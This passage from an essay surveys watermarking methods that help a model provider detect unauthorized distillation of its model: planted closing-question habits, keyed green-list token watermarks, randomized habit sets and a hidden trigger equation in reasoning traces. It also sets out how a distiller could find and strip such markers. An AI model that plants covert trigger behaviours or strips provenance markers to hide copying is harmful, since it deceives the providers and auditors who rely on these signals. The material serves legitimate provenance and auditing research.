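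A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. With 5,000 queries, the auditor could establish that the suspect's rate is above 1.67%. But the auditor needs to reject the hypothesis that the developer did not copy, and a developer who likes closing questions can train a model with a rate far above 1.67% without copying anybody.

A denser marker makes copying easier to detect. Qwen students trained on the full question marker asked a question in 41% of their answers. If unrelated assistants did so in 16% of theirs, an auditor could raise the threshold to 16 answers with a question out of 50, which would give about 0.4% false alarms and 93% detection. The 20% marker bothers users less, but it works only if unrelated assistants rarely have the same habit.

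The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of models tested. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, an auditor who screened 100 unrelated models would have about a 14% chance of wrongly accusing at least one.

### A teacher that already asks

A provider whose model already has the habit gains little by requesting it. If the teacher shows the marker in a share b of its ordinary answers and a share c of its prompted ones, and the provider prompts a fraction f of requests, the density rises from b to

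b + f(c − b)

For Llama 3.3 and the 20% question marker, f is 19.34%, c is 91.45% and b is 0.20%, so prompting raises the density by 17.6 percentage points from b. If b were 40%, the same prompting would raise the density only to 50%. An auditor would then need about 450 queries, rather than 50, to distinguish the marked teacher's students from the unmarked teacher's with similar error rates.

A student of either teacher has copied the provider's model, so the provider may not care about this distinction. But the evidence would then rest mainly on a fingerprint, a habit that nobody planted and that competitors may share. It would be better to choose a marker that the teacher almost never shows, and to check this before each new version. Llama 3.3 was a convenient teacher in this respect, but a provider whose assistant already closes with questions would have to suppress them in ordinary answers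 or plant a different habit.

### How a secret key fixes the chance rate

Token-level watermarks avoid the problem of an unknown baseline. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest argument for this. Despite the title, its method is a watermark in the sense used here, because the provider plants it. The provider draws a secret key at random, and for each pair of preceding tokens the key determines a green list containing half of the vocabulary.

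To audit a suspect, the provider gives it n pieces of text, no two of which end in the same pair of tokens, and records what share g of its next tokens are green. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's text is independent of the key. If so, each next token has a one-in-two chance of being green, whatever the suspect's habits, because the lists themselves are random. A model that overuses "quietly" will find the word on the green list in about half of the contexts. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values can stray from its expected value, then gives a conservative p-value:

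p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green, which was 0.5 in the experiments. If 52% of 10,000 next tokens are green, p is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. If 52% of only 1,000 tokens are green, p is 0.45, which is no evidence.

The provider sets γ, so nobody has to survey other companies' models to find it. The corresponding number for a closing question is how often assistants that did not copy end with one. The provider can only estimate that rate from a sample of assistants whose histories it doesn't fully know.

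Xu and colleagues also changed how the teacher plants the signal. The usual method adds the same bonus to every green token. Theirs uses a small stand-in for the unknown student, the proxy, and changes the score of each token t in proportion to

Δ_t = q_t × (1 − L) if t is green, and −q_t × L if it is red

where q_t is the probability that the proxy assigns to the token and L is the total probability of all the green tokens. This is an approximation to how much training on that token would raise the student's future preference for green. Suppose L is 0.6. A green token with probability 0.3 gets +0.12, a red one with the same probability gets −0.18, and a green token with probability 0.001 gets almost nothing. The method therefore doesn't push the teacher towards unlikely words that a student would barely learn from.

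The tests used school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students. In the most realistic setting, the auditor saw only the student's text, and the student came from a different model family than the proxy. There, the new method detected 55 of 100 marked students without flagging any of 100 unmarked ones, compared with 24% detection for the ordinary green list. Across all settings, the share of unmarked students with a p-value below any given threshold never exceeded that threshold, as the theory requires.

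A key guarantees this only if the test counts tokens properly. Yang and colleagues' 95.5% detection rate in the DNA experiment used a theoretical threshold. When they instead set the threshold so that 1% of sequences from an unmarked student exceeded it, detection fell to 45%. The second threshold must have been much higher, so some unmarked sequences scored far above what the theory predicts. Repetition is a likely cause, because DNA repeats itself and their formula counts a repeated pair of tokens several times, whereas Xu and colleagues count each pair once. The second threshold depends on the two or so highest-scoring sequences out of 200, so its exact value is uncertain. Combining ten sequences raised detection to 99.95%.

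### Imitation and indirect inheritance

A closing question can also appear in a model because somebody put it there on purpose. A company might add it with one sentence in a system prompt because it thinks users like to be asked about their projects. A competitor that could influence an innocent company's data could plant the habit to make that company look guilty. The provider could also notice a habit in a rival's model, adopt it, and later present it as an old watermark. Depositing a dated copy of the ledger with somebody independent before the suspect's release would rule this out. A keyed pattern is harder to forge because the forger needs the key, or enough marked text to learn the pattern.

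A suspect model can inherit a habit from the teacher even if its developer never sent the teacher a prompt. Users paste assistants' answers into forums, documentation and code repositories, and later models train on text from the web. A developer may also start from an open-weight model that somebody else distilled from the teacher, or buy training data written by such a model.

How often a model shows a habit is a poor guide to whether it copied the teacher directly or through another copy. Gemma and Qwen students kept 87 and 90% of the teacher's rate for the 20% question marker. If a copy of a copy lost the same proportion again, it would ask a question in about 14% of its answers, compared with 16% for a direct copy, and an audit of 50 or even 561 prompts could not reliably detect the difference. Roe and colleagues' chains of fine-tuned models suggest that a trait can persist through several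 such steps, though it often fades.

A secret key rules out coincidence but doesn't help establish whether the suspect model learned directly from the teacher. A p-value of one in a million means only that the suspect's text depends on the key, which could also be true of a model two steps removed from the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they applied their detection method to well-known models. They compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, with its earlier preview version and found that DeepSeek-R1 was the best match among the candidate teachers. R1 came out between the two versions, so its answers could have been in the later model's training data. But they treat this result as preliminary because the candidate teachers have probably learned from one another. If R1 had picked up a habit from a third company's model, finding that habit in QwQ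 would not be evidence that QwQ's developers had used the third model.

The 2026 accusations were about direct extraction through fraudulent accounts, and a habit in the finished model can only corroborate the account records. The evidence would be stronger if the provider gave different groups of accounts different markers. A model that learned from one group would then mainly show that group's marker, rather than the faint mixture of all the markers that a model would tend to pick up from the web. The provider would have to identify the group early, since the distillers allegedly spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

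### Comparing a suspect with its earlier version

An earlier version of the same model can partly replace the missing control. If 1% of version 1's answers included a question about the user's situation and 16% of version 2's do, the developer's long-standing preference for questions can't explain the difference. Rawat and colleagues' method needs token probabilities, but a visible habit can be measured by sending both versions the same prompts and counting how often it appears.

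Accuracy in their tests depended heavily on which models were used to set the threshold. Using students they had trained themselves, they first chose the threshold that best separated cases where the true teacher was among the candidates from cases where it was not. It classified 85.5% of those 76 cases correctly. Applied unchanged to public models distilled from R1, it was correct in 15 of 28 cases, little better than chance. When they reset the threshold using other students of R1, it was correct in 26 of 28. But when they tested students of a teacher that had not been used to set the threshold, accuracy was only 60.5%. The strength of the signal depended more on the teacher than on the student, so a threshold based on students of Llama 3.3 may be wrong for students of another company's assistant.

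Rawat and colleagues also found a statistically significant preference for the unusual characters of OpenAI's o1 and o3 in three versions of Google's Gemma 3, which they didn't expect to have learned from either model. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the p-value was 5 × 10⁻¹¹. They therefore relied on the size of the preference, which was clearly larger in o1's students. An audit of closing questions should do the same, and report how far the suspected model lies outside the range of other assistants.

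A change between versions still isn't proof of copying. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT ends its replies in 2026 for stylistic reasons, and another developer could as easily add questions as remove them. The comparison is most useful when the change happened while the provider was planting the marker and other companies' models didn't change in the same way.

### Several markers, chosen at random

Yang and colleagues suggest that a provider could combine the 20% question marker with the advisory one. If 1.67% of unmarked answers contain the question and 1.78% contain the advice, both would appear together in about 0.03% of them, provided the habits are independent. They probably aren't, because a developer who trains a model to take an interest in its users may get more of both.

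A provider could remove this objection by choosing the habits at random and using the selection as a key. It would list 20 harmless habits, all rare in current assistants, pick ten at random to plant, and deposit the selection with a third party. Later, the auditor would measure all 20 in the suspect and rank them by how far each exceeds its usual rate. If the suspect did not learn from the teacher, its ranking can't depend on the random draw, however talkative the suspect is. The chance that its top ten are exactly the planted ten is then 1 in 184,756, because there are 184,756 ways to choose ten habits from 20. The chance that at least nine match is about 1 in 1,800.

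The baseline rates no longer have to be exactly right, because the unplanted habits serve as controls within the same model. The disadvantage is to users, who would see two habits in the average answer if ten were planted at a density of 20% each, so the provider would have to use each one much less often. Yang and colleagues trained each student on a single marker, so we can't tell from their results whether a small model can learn ten, or how many would survive rewording. Finding the whole set also wouldn't establish that the student was trained directly on the provider's model, since the habits could have come through a third model.

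### A secret trigger hidden in the reasoning

A provider can also plant a habit that an ordinary model would be very unlikely to have. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes one such watermark. Before releasing the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, the provider has another model rewrite it and, in 10% of cases, hide an arbitrary equation, "x137 = 666", in the text. The provider later prompts a suspect model with "x137 =" and checks whether it answers "666".

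The researchers trained three student models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics solutions and compared this watermark with four others. They repeated each test 100 times. False alarms are positive results on models that had not been distilled from the teacher. The ranges cover the three student models.

| Watermark | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms with 5 queries | False alarms with 20 queries |
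|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation added by a rewriter | 55–100% | 99–100% | 0% | 0–2% |
| Same equation, inserted directly | 27–84% | 52–100% | 0% | 0–2% |
| Green list | 0–39% | 0–88% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Hidden wave in word probabilities | 1% | 4–8% | 1–2% | 7–16% |
| Synonym replacement | 94–99% | 100% | 76–80% | 99–100% |

The last row shows what happens when a test uses the wrong baseline. The synonym watermark replaces certain words with chosen substitutes, and the baseline for its test is that a model without the watermark would pick the chosen word one time in three. Suppose ordinary models actually pick it half the time. In 30 choices, the expected count would be 10 and the actual count about 15, which is suspicious but not decisive. In 300 choices, the expected count would be 100 and the actual count about 150, which is about six standard deviations too many. This would explain why the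 false-alarm rate rose as the researchers asked more questions, and a test for closing questions could fail in the same way.

The equation avoids the problem because models almost never produce it unless they learned it from the teacher. The false-alarm figures come from three small undistilled models rather than deployed assistants, but this matters less here than for a closing question, since no developer has a reason to teach an assistant that x137 is 666. A longer random number would be safer still, because a model might guess 666. An appendix to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports tests of more meaningful triggers. One makes the student name "Canada Goose" as its teacher. Another makes it answer "Yes" when asked whether it learned from watermarked outputs. This seems a poor choice because an unrelated model may also say yes.

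The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8 to 91.0% with rewriting. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of detection rates, the same teacher model scored 67%, but on a different set of problems. Attempts to remove the equation lowered the students' accuracy and left the watermark detectable. Deleting three tokens on either side of every equals sign cut accuracy by 44 to 57 percentage points, and paraphrasing cut it by 27 to 37.

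But the researchers assumed that the distiller didn't know what to look for. The training set contained about 5,200 solutions, so roughly 520 would have included the same irrelevant equation. A distiller who listed odd strings that recur across unrelated problems could find "x137" and delete only that. The trigger also has to be in text that customers receive, and many providers now hide their models' reasoning. In a visible answer, a stray equation would look like a mistake.

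The need for secrecy also limits how often the provider can use a trigger. A third party can repeat the test only if it knows the trigger, and once the trigger is public, the suspect's developer can block the response to it and anyone else can plant the same response. A provider would need to keep several triggers in reserve and reveal them one at a time.
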